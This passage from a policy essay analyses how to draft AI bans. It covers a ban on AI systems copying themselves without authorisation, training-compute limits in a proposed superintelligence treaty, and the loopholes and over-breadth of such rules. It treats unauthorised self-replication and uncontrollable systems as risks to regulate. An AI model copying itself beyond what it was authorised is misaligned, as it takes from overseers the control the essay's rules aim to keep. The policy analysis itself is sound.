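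The developer might also choose favourable test conditions, as armies could when they measured how often cluster bomblets failed. Drafters could prevent this by having an independent tester choose the conditions and the number of attempts, and test the system with the tools that users are likely to have. They could also let the regulator prohibit a system that scored below the threshold for a ban if other evidence showed that it was dangerous.

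The last version is a use test:

> No company may let an AI system copy itself without authorisation on a public network, except for research.

A company could describe a commercial project as research, or ask a government agency to run the system, since the ban binds only companies. Police in the American cities that banned facial recognition similarly obtained results from agencies outside the ban. The repaired version would also bind public bodies and individuals, and would forbid everyone it binds from asking others to do what they may not do themselves. It would allow research only in an isolated facility, with a regulator's approval for a limited time. Governments might still demand a national security exemption, as France did during the AI Act negotiations, and better drafting could not remove the pressure to grant one.

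### The risk of banning harmless systems

Most of these repairs widen the ban, which strengthens the objection that fixed limits set early may forbid harmless systems. For example, the effect test could prohibit a customer-service program that starts extra copies of itself when many people call, if nobody had authorised the copies. San Francisco made a similar mistake when its facial recognition ban covered its employees' phones. At the Athens Roundtable, some participants warned that overly broad rules to protect children could violate children's freedom of expression and stop them from learning to live with AI.

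The superintelligence treaty would affect far more systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would have prohibited both training runs, although neither produced anything close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal gives up beneficial AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry, and agree that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

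Scher and colleagues mainly reply that setting the limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. Governments can raise a limit that is too low, and developers can train the delayed models later. But if the limit is too high, someone may build a system that humans cannot control, and the damage may be irreversible. They prefer a low limit because no one knows how much training would produce such a system. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the costs, though someone who thought the chance was one in a million might reasonably disagree.

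The Global Call's organisers add that waiting could leave governments with less technical and political room to act. The history of weapons bans gives this argument some support. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers when armies had bought few of them, whereas by 2023 Ukraine's neighbours had seen how useful landmines could be. But drafters who act early know less about what they are banning. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had to leave part of their rule on future weapons to later talks because they could not yet describe the technology.

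One compromise is to set limits early but make them adjustable. The superintelligence treaty would let its members change the training limits, and it is designed so that only a few governments need to agree. At first, its executive council would consist only of the United States and China. A small council could quickly permit a kind of system that proved harmless, but it could also quickly loosen a limit for commercial or military reasons, as the US government did with its chip controls. Requiring a public safety case and several months' notice before any loosening would slow both kinds of change, but delaying a harmless system is usually easier to reverse than permitting a dangerous one.

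The objection is stronger against a limit on training than against a ban on unauthorised copying. A training limit stops a developer from making a model, whatever the model would have done. The customer-service company could comply with the copying ban by approving a maximum number of copies in advance, and its customers would notice no difference.
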